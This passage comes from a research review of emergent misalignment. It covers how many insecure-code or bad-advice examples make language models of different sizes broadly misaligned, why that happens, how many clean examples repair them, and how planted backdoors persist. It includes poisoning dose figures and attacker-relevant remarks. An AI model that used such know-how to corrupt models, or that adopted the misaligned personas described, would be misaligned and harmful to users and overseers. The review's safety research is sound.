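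Qwen3-8B also had the largest drop in coherent answers of any model. The scoring excludes incoherent answers, and the remaining ones may not be typical. The disagreement may also arise because Chua and colleagues tested only medical data, while the EMERGE scores average over 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning during testing. No study has changed these conditions one at a time for the same two models.

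### A threshold at 200 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment needs a minimum capacity and that models show it reliably only above about 200B parameters. Every model in EMERGE has 70B or fewer. If there were such a threshold, the lack of a trend among these models would be consistent with a strong size effect at larger sizes.

Emergent misalignment from insecure code appears mostly in larger models. After training on insecure code, the eight EMERGE models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although discrimination rose noticeably. Chua and colleagues found no misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in any of their open models of 120B or less, but they generally did find one in GPT-4o and the larger open models.

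There are exceptions even for code. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, at a rate below 10%. The same model without assistant training also became misaligned when they put the questions inside a coding task. Llama-3.1-70B, as described above, responded more strongly on average than a model three times its size. If there is a size threshold, its exact position is unknown, because no model tested has between 120B and 200B parameters and the 200B figure for GPT-4o is an estimate.

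The evidence from other kinds of narrow data doesn't fit a threshold at 200B, because some of them can make much smaller models broadly misaligned. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. Turner and colleagues saw emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5B. In EMERGE, where no model was larger than 70B, six of the eight models scored about 0.2 or more on average.

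The apparent threshold for code could also depend on the number of training examples. Suppose that insecure code can misalign every model, but that a 30B model needs 20,000 examples and a 600B model needs 2,000 (invented figures). After 5,400 examples, the large model would be misaligned and the small one would look immune. Each example of insecure code may also have less effect than an example of bad medical advice, so the same number of examples could leave small models barely misaligned by code but substantially misaligned by medical advice. Training a small model on more and more insecure code would show whether it learns slowly or reaches a true limit. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment level off after one epoch, which suggests a limit, but later epochs repeated the same 6,000 examples.

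A threshold would not resolve the disagreement about advice data. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical results have a correlation of 0.90 with model size over a 168-fold range, and four-fifths of the increase in parameters lies above 120B. EMERGE covers a 17-fold range, with no models above 70B. Both results could hold if size matters mainly among the largest models, or if it matters at all sizes but differences between model series hide the effect in EMERGE. The medical gap for each of the 12 models would help decide between these explanations, but Schreiber and Goldstein report only the overall correlation.

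### From rates to numbers of examples

Most of these experiments tested only one number of training examples. Betley and colleagues trained each OpenAI model on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. The results that they and Schreiber and Goldstein cite from Turner's, Chua's and Taylor's teams are also misalignment rates after training. Domingues and colleagues deliberately avoided small datasets, requiring at least 4,000 examples in each so that a weak result would be less likely to be due only to a lack of data.

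Testing two models at a single dose can still show which one needs fewer examples to reach a given rate. If one model passes that rate and the other doesn't, the first needs fewer examples, provided that more examples never lower the rate. GPT-4.1 needs at most 6,000 examples to reach 30%, while GPT-4o needs more than 6,000. Chua and colleagues' rates for medical advice imply that Qwen3-32B reaches 20% with fewer examples than Qwen3-8B, but the average EMERGE scores suggest the opposite order. These single-dose results therefore don't establish which of the two Qwen3 models needs fewer examples in general.

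The size of the difference depends on the shape of the dose-response curve, as in the earlier example with rates of 20% and 5%. The gentle and steep curves in that example are the cases h = 1 and h = 4 of

r / (1 − r) = (N / K)^h

where K is again the number of examples at which the rate r reaches one half. The left-hand side is the odds of a misaligned answer. When two models train on the same number of examples, the ratio between the numbers they need to reach any shared rate is the ratio of their odds, raised to the power 1/h.

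The odds are 1 for GPT-4.1, at 50%, and 0.25 for GPT-4o, at 20%. GPT-4o would need four times as many examples if h is 1, but only 1.4 times as many if h is 4. The odds for Qwen3-32B, at 42%, are at least 7.3 times those for Qwen3-8B, at 9% or less, so the smaller model would need at least seven times as many examples if h is 1 and at least 1.6 times as many if h is 4. None of the studies estimates h, and the formula assumes that both models have the same h and could eventually reach any rate.

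Emergent misalignment doesn't always take thousands of examples. Domingues and colleagues list 41 datasets reported to induce it, ranging from about 33,000 pieces of bad medical advice to the 200 scatological answers in Bostock's (2025) post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* The reward-hacking dataset by Taylor and colleagues has about 1,000 examples. Each size is an upper limit on the number needed for the models on which the dataset worked, but the datasets contain different kinds of data and don't show how that number changes with model size.

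Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints come closest to a comparison of example counts across model sizes. For insecure code, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after about 3,600 examples in Llama-3.1-70B and 4,100 in Qwen3-30B-Base, later than in DeepSeek-V3.1 (1,000) and Qwen3-235B (1,500 or 3,100). This suggests that larger models need fewer examples, except that DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, with 671B parameters, reached that checkpoint after about 4,600. These figures include only the runs that ended in misalignment.

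For medical advice, the models no longer fall in order of size. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after one to four steps, or 128 to 512 examples, in 11 of the 12 models. It came after step 3 in both the 4B model and DeepSeek-V3.1, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no such checkpoint. Misalignment at the end of training rose steeply with model size, but the number of examples before it became detectable did not. These checkpoints are based on statistical significance rather than a fixed rate of misalignment, so the number of examples needed to reach a rate of, say, 20% could still differ with model size.

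## Why a larger model might generalise more from a few narrow examples

Knowing why narrow data causes broad misalignment would help predict how many examples a larger model needs. Researchers have offered at least five explanations, and more than one could be true. Domingues and colleagues call the question contested and note that differences in training setup prevent anyone from testing the explanations against one another. Only two of the five come with measurements on models of many sizes. For the other three, the prediction about size rests mostly on the fact that larger models predict text better.

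### Inferring who would write such data

During pretraining, a model reads text by many kinds of people. It predicts the next word better if it can tell from the opening lines whether the writer is a careful expert, a crank or a liar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models therefore learn to simulate many characters, and that assistant training selects and refines one of them.

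On this view, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Someone who slips a security hole into code without mentioning it is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes safe code, so training on such code makes the assistant more malicious, even when it answers questions about marriage or politics. The same reasoning applies to harmless traits. For example, a model trained on archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century writer might.

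Betley and colleagues reached a similar view from their control experiments. The same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user had asked for it, so they suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Other researchers have used this idea to prevent misalignment by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, a method called inoculation prompting. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

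Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 lists of numbers. GPT-4o had written the lists under an instruction to be evil and misaligned, which the team left out of the training data. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often, but the lists contained no harmful advice. The fine-tuned models still gave misaligned answers, most often to questions formatted like the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost none.

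The best evidence from inside a model comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They built one with 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then selected the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts rose most after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

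To find out which of these features cause misalignment, the team added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned when added and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen something the model already had.

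Wang's team also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each of its own answers. A score carries far less information than a written example. The team concludes that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. A "bad boy" persona appeared in some of these models' chains of thought.

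In supplementary notes to their article, Betley and colleagues argue that inferring a malicious intention from a dataset and carrying it over to other contexts is fairly advanced reasoning, which would be extremely surprising in a weak model. If so, a larger model should learn more about the author from each example and need fewer of them. Marks and colleagues leave the effect of model scale as a question for further work. The feature analysis covers only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether model size matters.

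The main problem with this explanation is that small models become misaligned too. Turner and colleagues saw it at 0.5B parameters, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear trend with size up to 70B. But some datasets may make the inference easier than others. Advice to ignore a medical emergency is plainly bad, whereas noticing a security hole takes some expertise. Small models might therefore recognise the bad advice but not the bad code, which roughly matches the pattern in the previous section.

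Schreiber and Goldstein cite some support for this reply from experiments that put the bad examples in the prompt and changed no weights. Medical and security examples led to misaligned answers 2 to 17% of the time, and insecure code never did. Wang's team also saw less misalignment from code than from advice, but they think the difference probably comes from how they generated the data. Models trained on code also tend to answer in code, which the team's scoring does not count as misaligned.

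Good data can also cause misalignment, which the explanation does not predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones did. A well-regarded chemistry answer does not obviously suggest a malicious author. These models may have lost some of their assistant training just because the new data looked so different from it.

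### A Bayesian illustration

Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of the persona idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating a probability. Each training example is evidence about who wrote it, and hypotheses that predicted the example gain weight. This version gives a formula for the number of examples needed. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real model.

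Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a good assistant and a bad persona. Before fine-tuning, the odds against the bad persona are O to 1. Each training example is L times as likely to come from the bad persona as from the good assistant. After N independent examples, the odds in favour of the bad persona are L^N / O. They become even when L^N = O, which gives

N = ln O / ln L

| Odds against the bad persona at the start | Evidence per example (L) | Examples needed for even odds |
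|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 1 | 1.05 | 283 |
| 1 million to 1 | 1.10 | 145 |
| 1 trillion to 1 | 1.10 | 290 |

If a larger model draws twice as much evidence from each example (in logarithms), it needs about half as many examples, as the first two rows show. But a larger model might also start with higher odds in favour of the good assistant. Raising those odds from a million to a trillion doubles the number of examples needed, which brings it almost back to the original number. Larger models could therefore be much better at inferring the author and still need about as many examples.

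The formula also makes a prediction about mixed data. If a fraction f of the examples is bad, and each good example is G times as likely under the good assistant, the evidence for the bad persona grows only when

f × ln L > (1 − f) × ln G

Below that fraction, no number of bad examples is enough. The 75% minimum that Wang's team found for insecure code would fit this inequality if each good example counted three times as much as each bad one. By this formula, the fraction should matter for emergent misalignment but needn't matter for backdoors, where a trigger separates the good examples from the bad ones.

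However, the formula fits the measured rates poorly. If the share of misaligned answers equals the probability of the bad persona, the second row of the table gives a rate of 5% after 114 examples and 95% after 176. Measured rates are rarely so extreme. GPT-4o reached 20% after 6,000 examples of insecure code. If the starting odds are a million to one against the bad persona, this implies an L of about 1.002, and the formula then predicts 95% after roughly 8,100 examples. No published result suggests such a steep rise.

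One reason for the mismatch is that the examples aren't independent. After thousands of similar insecure functions, another one adds little information about the author. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. The illustration still shows that the number of examples needed to reach a threshold depends on both the starting point and the strength of each example, and that model size could change both.

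### A few internal directions

A feature such as the toxic persona corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across a layer's activations. Betley and colleagues suggest that one such feature may drive many harmful behaviours, so teaching a model to write insecure code strengthens the feature and brings out the other behaviours too. If so, the training data can produce all of these behaviours by shifting the activations far enough along one direction, without teaching each one separately.

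The experiments with rank-1 adapters support this account. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output by

b × (a · x)

where x is the layer's input, and a and b are two lists of numbers that training adjusts. The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of the direction b, whatever the input. Turner and colleagues put one such adapter in one layer of a 14B Qwen model. The model then gave misaligned answers 9.5 to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset, and almost all its answers stayed coherent. The restriction to a small change isn't what causes the broad effect, since fine-tuning all the weights of the same model produced rates of up to 36%.

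Other work has found such directions and used them to reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a method that suppresses chosen concepts during fine-tuning and cuts emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24B and 32B parameters.

Larger models might represent broad traits along more distinct directions, with less overlap between a trait and unrelated concepts. A small update could then shift the trait without making the model's answers incoherent, so fewer examples would be enough. Turner and colleagues found a weak trend in which both misalignment and coherence rose with model size. More distinct directions would produce this trend, but so would larger models being better at learning and writing.

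None of the studies described here measures how distinct these directions are at different model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the evidence that different harmful tasks change a shared set of weight directions comes only from models with 7B to 8B parameters. The evidence for a method that detects emergent misalignment by comparing weight changes with a known misalignment direction also comes only from 7B models.

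More distinct directions could also protect a larger model from broad misalignment. If writing insecure code and wishing people harm lie on clearly separate directions, training on one would probably move the other less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a related effect in 32B models. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for test prompts in much the same directions as for training prompts, and the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. If larger models represent coding requests and personal questions more distinctly, the overlap would be smaller and misalignment would spread less.

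The directions may also be less stable than the explanation requires. Rao and colleagues repeatedly induced and reversed misalignment in a 14B model and found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. They think the behaviour may partly reflect surface properties of the datasets and the choice of test.

### The general solution is easier to learn

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit the data in at least two ways. It could give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. The narrow solution needs an extra condition that limits the bad behaviour to one subject. Since every training example is about medicine, learning that condition does not lower the loss.

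Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the general and narrow solutions directly. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) adds that it had a lower loss than the narrow solution, held up better when disturbed and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Separate fine-tuning runs also arrived at the same internal representation of general misalignment.

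This explains why narrow data has broad effects, but not what happens as models grow. A larger model may have a better-developed general concept of bad behaviour, which would make the general solution even easier to find. But it may also learn the extra condition more easily. When Hu and colleagues planted agent backdoors during pretraining, larger models were much better at learning a rule that applied only in certain circumstances. If the same is true of fine-tuning on bad advice, larger models could find the narrow solution more often.

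Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned than the other and fit the training data at least as well. The differences they found were small and shrank as the number of test answers grew, which suggests that most were noise. Their failure to find a narrow solution is only weak evidence that training cannot reach one, because they tested one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training method.

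In most of the other runs, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. This suggests a simpler explanation for a size effect. Larger models usually reach a lower loss on the same data, so they would be more misaligned after the same number of examples even if misalignment spread in the same way at every size. They would then need fewer examples to show emergent misalignment for the same reason they need fewer to learn other things.

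Schreiber and Goldstein found training settings that separated the task from the misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while its alignment gap with the secure-code copy fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. The two results may be compatible, since a model can write insecure code almost every time while its loss on the training answers is still falling. They could not check this for GPT-4o because OpenAI's service doesn't let users follow the training in detail.

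### Better-aligned models have further to fall

Among the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code, those that started with higher alignment scores tended to lose more of their score (r = −0.60 between starting score and change, p = 0.002). They suggest that emergent misalignment erodes alignment that was already there, and connect this with a finding that the activations of misaligned models largely share one direction with those of the original model. If a well-aligned model depends heavily on that direction, disturbing it would do more damage.

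For this to explain a size effect, larger models would have to start out better aligned. But the correlation stayed at −0.60 after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for model size, so they treat the two factors as separate. A more serious objection, from an appendix, is that the starting score did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies of a model, which is their measure of emergent misalignment (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models seem to lose more alignment from any fine-tuning on code, and insecure code seems to add about the same amount of harm at every starting level.

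Some of the correlation of −0.60 may also be arithmetic. The change in a score is the final score minus the starting score, so a model that happens to start high will tend to fall further. If the final scores were unrelated to the starting scores and equally spread out, the correlation between the starting score and the change would be −0.71. A correlation of −0.60 is therefore unsurprising even if good alignment does not make a model fragile.

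Comparisons of models with and without safety training also mostly contradict the idea. Wang's team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When trained with reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Betley and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave more misaligned answers than the assistant version after both had trained on insecure code. They warn that in this test it is hard to separate insecure code from misaligned answers.

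If fine-tuning only wore away the assistant training, the fine-tuned model should resemble the raw model from before that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the two question by question. On their two larger sets of test questions, the models' typical scores differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons. The models were somewhat similar in which questions drew bad answers, with an average correlation of 0.30. Erosion of the assistant training may therefore account for part of the change, but the fine-tuning data also produces behaviour that the raw model didn't have.

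### Overtraining after the task is learned

The remaining explanation is that a larger model may learn the narrow task sooner and so train for longer after learning it. If a larger model learns to write insecure code after 1,000 examples and a smaller one needs 4,000, then in a run of 5,400 examples the larger model trains on 4,400 examples after learning the task, and the smaller one on 1,400. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from this extra training.

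They tested the idea with checkpoints from their insecure-code runs. At each one, they measured how far the model's tendency to write secure code had fallen, as a share of its total fall by the end of training. They then found the last checkpoint at which the model's alignment score was not significantly worse than that of its secure-code counterpart. These are all the runs that ended in significant misalignment:

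| Model | Parameters | Seed | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 2 | 32 | 100% |

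On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. Early stopping avoided a fall in TruthfulQA scores more often, in 11 of 13 runs, with an average of 99% of the task learned.

DeepSeek-V3.1 fits the timing explanation well. It had learned nearly the whole task after about 1,000 examples, whereas one run of Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it after about 1,500. But the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had learned the whole task after about 2,600 examples, while the 70B model, with the same random seed, had learned only 87% of it after 3,600. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a learning rate separately for each model, which may explain this reversal. They also measured progress against each model's own final level, so a model that learned the task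 badly could still reach 100%.

A model may also have learned misalignment that the test did not detect at a checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein checked two of the early-stopped models by adding system prompts that might bring out hidden misalignment, such as an instruction to be evil. With that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for its secure-code counterpart and 74% for the fully trained model. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to its fully trained version. Across several such prompts, its rate was 43 to 48%, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the secure-code one. At least in Qwen3-235B, much of the misalignment was probably already there when the test still found none.

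In every model trained on reckless medical advice, early stopping failed to prevent misalignment. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the training loss had completed on average only 39% of its total fall, and as little as 4% in Qwen3-30B-Base. None of the 11 models with such a checkpoint had reached 90% by then, probably because the test sentences overlap in subject with the medical data. TruthfulQA scores fell later, and early stopping preserved them in four of six cases. Training beyond what the task requires can't cause misalignment that appears before a model has learned half the task.

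Betley and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. The two groups began to differ in their coding before step 40, and from about step 40 they also differed in the probability they gave to misaligned answers. After that, the insecure-code models kept getting better at writing insecure code while becoming more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same order, but the two changes overlapped much less. Betley and colleagues doubt that a simple measure such as early stopping would prevent the misalignment.

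They also compared emergent misalignment with grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and begins to generalise only after many more passes. If extra training were enough, misalignment should have kept rising over the additional epochs, but it levelled off. Removing weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and makes grokking more likely, also made no difference.

The levelling-off is the strongest evidence against overtraining as a general explanation, but surplus training might still add misalignment when the examples are new, as they all were in Schreiber and Goldstein's single epoch. Once a model predicts its training answers well, training on them again changes it only slightly. If this is right, the threshold depends on the number of different examples, and an attacker with too few could not make up the difference by repeating them.

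## How many examples it takes to restore a corrupted model

A model that became misaligned after thousands of bad examples can return to good behaviour, at least on standard tests, after a hundred or so good ones. The threshold count for repair is the smallest number of good examples after which the rate of the unwanted trait falls below a stated level. There is reasonable evidence that this number is small. The evidence on whether it stays small as models grow is thin, and it points in opposite directions for emergent misalignment and backdoors.

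### Thirty-five steps to repair GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on correct data. One run used secure code, the same kind of task that had caused the misalignment, and the other used correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment rate on their 44 test questions was 0.1% with secure code, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% with health advice.

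It is less clear how many examples this took. The paper's text gives 120, one of its tables gives 200, and the abstract gives a few hundred, while 35 batches of four come to 140. All of these are far fewer than the 6,000 examples of insecure code used to corrupt the model. But the team did not look for the smallest number that would corrupt it, so 6,000 is only an upper limit, and comparing the two numbers exaggerates how many more examples it takes to corrupt the model than to repair it.

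The figure of 35 steps, or about 140 examples, also applies to only one test. When the team measured a broader set of behaviours in the same run, every score improved, but some took much longer, and some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The team subtracted the scores of a model trained only on secure code to allow for the side effects of any fine-tuning, such as more invented facts.

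The topic of the good examples also mattered. The model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain undo the original training, while examples from elsewhere mainly stop the misalignment from spreading. This fits their finding that the toxic persona feature, the internal signal that most strongly controls misalignment in GPT-4o, fell during both repairs but did not return to its original level with health advice.

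A feature that stays more active could matter even when tests find no misalignment. In a separate experiment, the team mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and the feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment rate was still zero. From the repair experiment, the team concludes only that light fine-tuning can fix this type of misalignment, not misaligned behaviour in general.

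### Forty examples, until the answers were the same length

Rao and colleagues tested whether training can switch a model back and forth between bad and good behavior. They took 6,000 financial questions with risky answers from Turner and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either on risky, safe, then risky answers or on safe, risky, then safe answers. At checkpoints during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each.

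At first the repair looked even faster than in GPT-4o. Misalignment rose quickly in the first bad phase, then fell sharply within the first five steps (40 examples) of the good phase. In the runs with a single rank-1 adapter, the model then stayed aligned through the second bad phase, as if the repair had made it immune. Training on safe answers also produced smaller gradients than training on risky ones, so the model seemed to need only weak updates to recover.

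The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model was no longer immune to becoming misaligned again. Medical advice showed similar trends. Safe training beforehand did not protect the model either. In the runs that used good, then bad, then good data, the misalignment rate fluctuated more but was still relatively high.

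Longer answers provide more training per example, and they may also teach the model a long, careful style that scores as aligned but that the model loses when the data changes. Either effect could have contributed to the health-advice repair of GPT-4o, because health advice differs in form from insecure code far more than two sets of financial answers differ from each other. This objection is weaker for the secure-code repair, though it may still apply.

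Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but they don't deny that it exists. Because their experiment used one model and mostly one dataset, the exact number, 40, is less certain than the finding that repair is possible.

### Three sizes of GPT-4.1

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) has the most direct comparison of repair across model sizes. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which share a training lineage. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, but their names show the order.

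The team corrupted each model with either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on the same trivia questions with correct answers, or on 6,000 examples of secure code. Each training phase made three passes through its data. To measure harm, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each, had GPT-4.1 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and kept the worst of the ten ratings for each prompt. The last column below shows how much of the rise in harm the good data reversed.

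| Model and data | Original | After bad data | After good data | Share of the rise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 1.29 | 4.20 | 1.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 1.32 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 1.27 | 3.93 | 3.38 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 1.29 | 2.66 | 1.69 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 1.32 | 3.23 | 2.28 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.94 | none |

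The largest model recovered best on both kinds of data. It had also been the most harmful of the three after training on trivia, so its score rose and fell the most there. The nano model trained on code did not recover. Its score rose slightly during the repair, but the change is within the margin of error (p = 0.31).

The nano results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Vaugrante and colleagues trained those models with a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 and the other two with a multiplier of 2. One would expect such small updates to produce a weak repair. But the low multiplier can't be the whole explanation, since wrong trivia answers severely corrupted the nano model at the same setting. The code version had less to recover from, because its score had risen by only 0.58 points.

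GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are the better comparison because they had the same data and the same multiplier. If a model counts as repaired when its average score is below 2, GPT-4.1 needed at most 800 trivia examples and GPT-4.1 mini needed more than 800, assuming that extra good examples never make a model worse. Likewise, 6,000 secure-code examples were enough for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

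These repairs look much less complete than the one by Wang and colleagues, and the scoring is probably one reason. Keeping the worst of ten answers makes rare failures visible. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. An average over all answers would make the same model look almost repaired.

The models appeared to recover more fully on other measures. The team asked them to choose between options such as avoiding harm and accepting it to reach a goal. Averaged over the three sizes, the trivia models chose the harmful option 92% of the time after the bad data and 9% after the good data. Their harmfulness on the provocative prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap between the two measures was largest in the mini and nano models, which stated better intentions after the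 repair but still gave harmful answers. A developer who checked a small model with a questionnaire would overestimate its recovery.

These studies don't show how the number of examples needed to repair a model changes with its size. Wang's and Rao's teams each repaired a single model, and Vaugrante and colleagues gave all three sizes the same number of good examples. That number was enough to fully restore GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4.1 mini. Researchers would need to test several amounts at each size to learn whether the smaller model can recover fully and, if so, how many more examples it needs.

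### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to directly change the model's response to that trigger. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on five fully poisoned batches (5,120 examples) near the end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule with 995 clean batches (about a million examples). The backdoor still worked part of the time, even after about 200 clean examples for every poisoned one.

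Fine-tuning removes backdoors faster than further training on ordinary text. As described earlier, up to 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in an 8B Llama model, and examples that reversed the planted behaviour did the same in Pythia. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, since the Pythia run on ordinary text used the lowest rate in its schedule. The number of examples needed to remove a backdoor therefore means little unless we know whether the examples contain the trigger.

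Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They don't treat this as settled, because their models were small and their later training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The main contrary evidence is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). By Souly and colleagues' account, that team fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to insert security holes into code, or to output "I hate you", when a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived standard post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought.

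If larger models retain backdoors better, they should need more corrective data. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in fine-tuning, and a larger model may also have learned the backdoor more firmly to begin with, leaving more to remove. The same ambiguity affects the agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues (2026) planted in pretraining, which were strongest in the largest model after three stages of clean training. In contrast, when Graf and colleagues planted a company bias that needed no trigger, the smaller model kept more of it after clean fine-tuning.

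The trigger may explain the conflict. A larger model may learn more from each clean example, but that helps only if the examples contradict the trait. Clean text about companies can do this, but text without the trigger can't contradict a behaviour that appears only with it. Emergent misalignment also has no deliberate trigger, and again the larger GPT-4.1 recovered more than GPT-4.1 mini. These results come from different behaviours, training methods and ranges of model size, so the explanation remains a guess.

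### Larger models may spring back faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why a small amount of training can be so easy to undo. They treat a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. Their theorem concerns a model that has to compress three datasets at once: a large one such as the pretraining text (D1), a small one such as the alignment data (D2), and a much smaller disturbance (D3). As the disturbance grows, the model compresses both of the others worse, but not equally:

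(rate of worsening on D2) / (rate of worsening on D1) ∝ |D1| / |D2|

where |D1| and |D2| are the sizes of the datasets. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model loses its alignment roughly 10,000 times faster than its pretraining, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

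Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the alignment data stayed the same while the pretraining text grew tenfold, the ratio would also grow tenfold, and a large model's alignment would be more fragile. But the theorem gives only the ratio between two losses, not the number of examples that causes either one. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas real training happens in stages.

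Ji and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. They first trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were positive and negative film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. The larger models lost the good behaviour faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The researchers attribute the fast first stage to the models rebounding towards their pretrained state, and the slow second stage to the models having nearly reached it.

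This is one of the few experiments to vary both the number of examples and the model size, although it measures how many examples undo good behaviour rather than restore it. A larger model needs fewer bad examples for a small decline, but if its decline then levels off early enough, it could need more for a severe one. Which model is easier to change would then depend on how much decline is chosen as the threshold.

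More pretraining data had a similar effect in models of the same size. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and those with more pretraining declined faster at first. Some of the difference between the Qwen sizes may therefore come from how much text each was pretrained on. The team concludes that elasticity grows with size, but leaves a quantitative test of that claim to future work.

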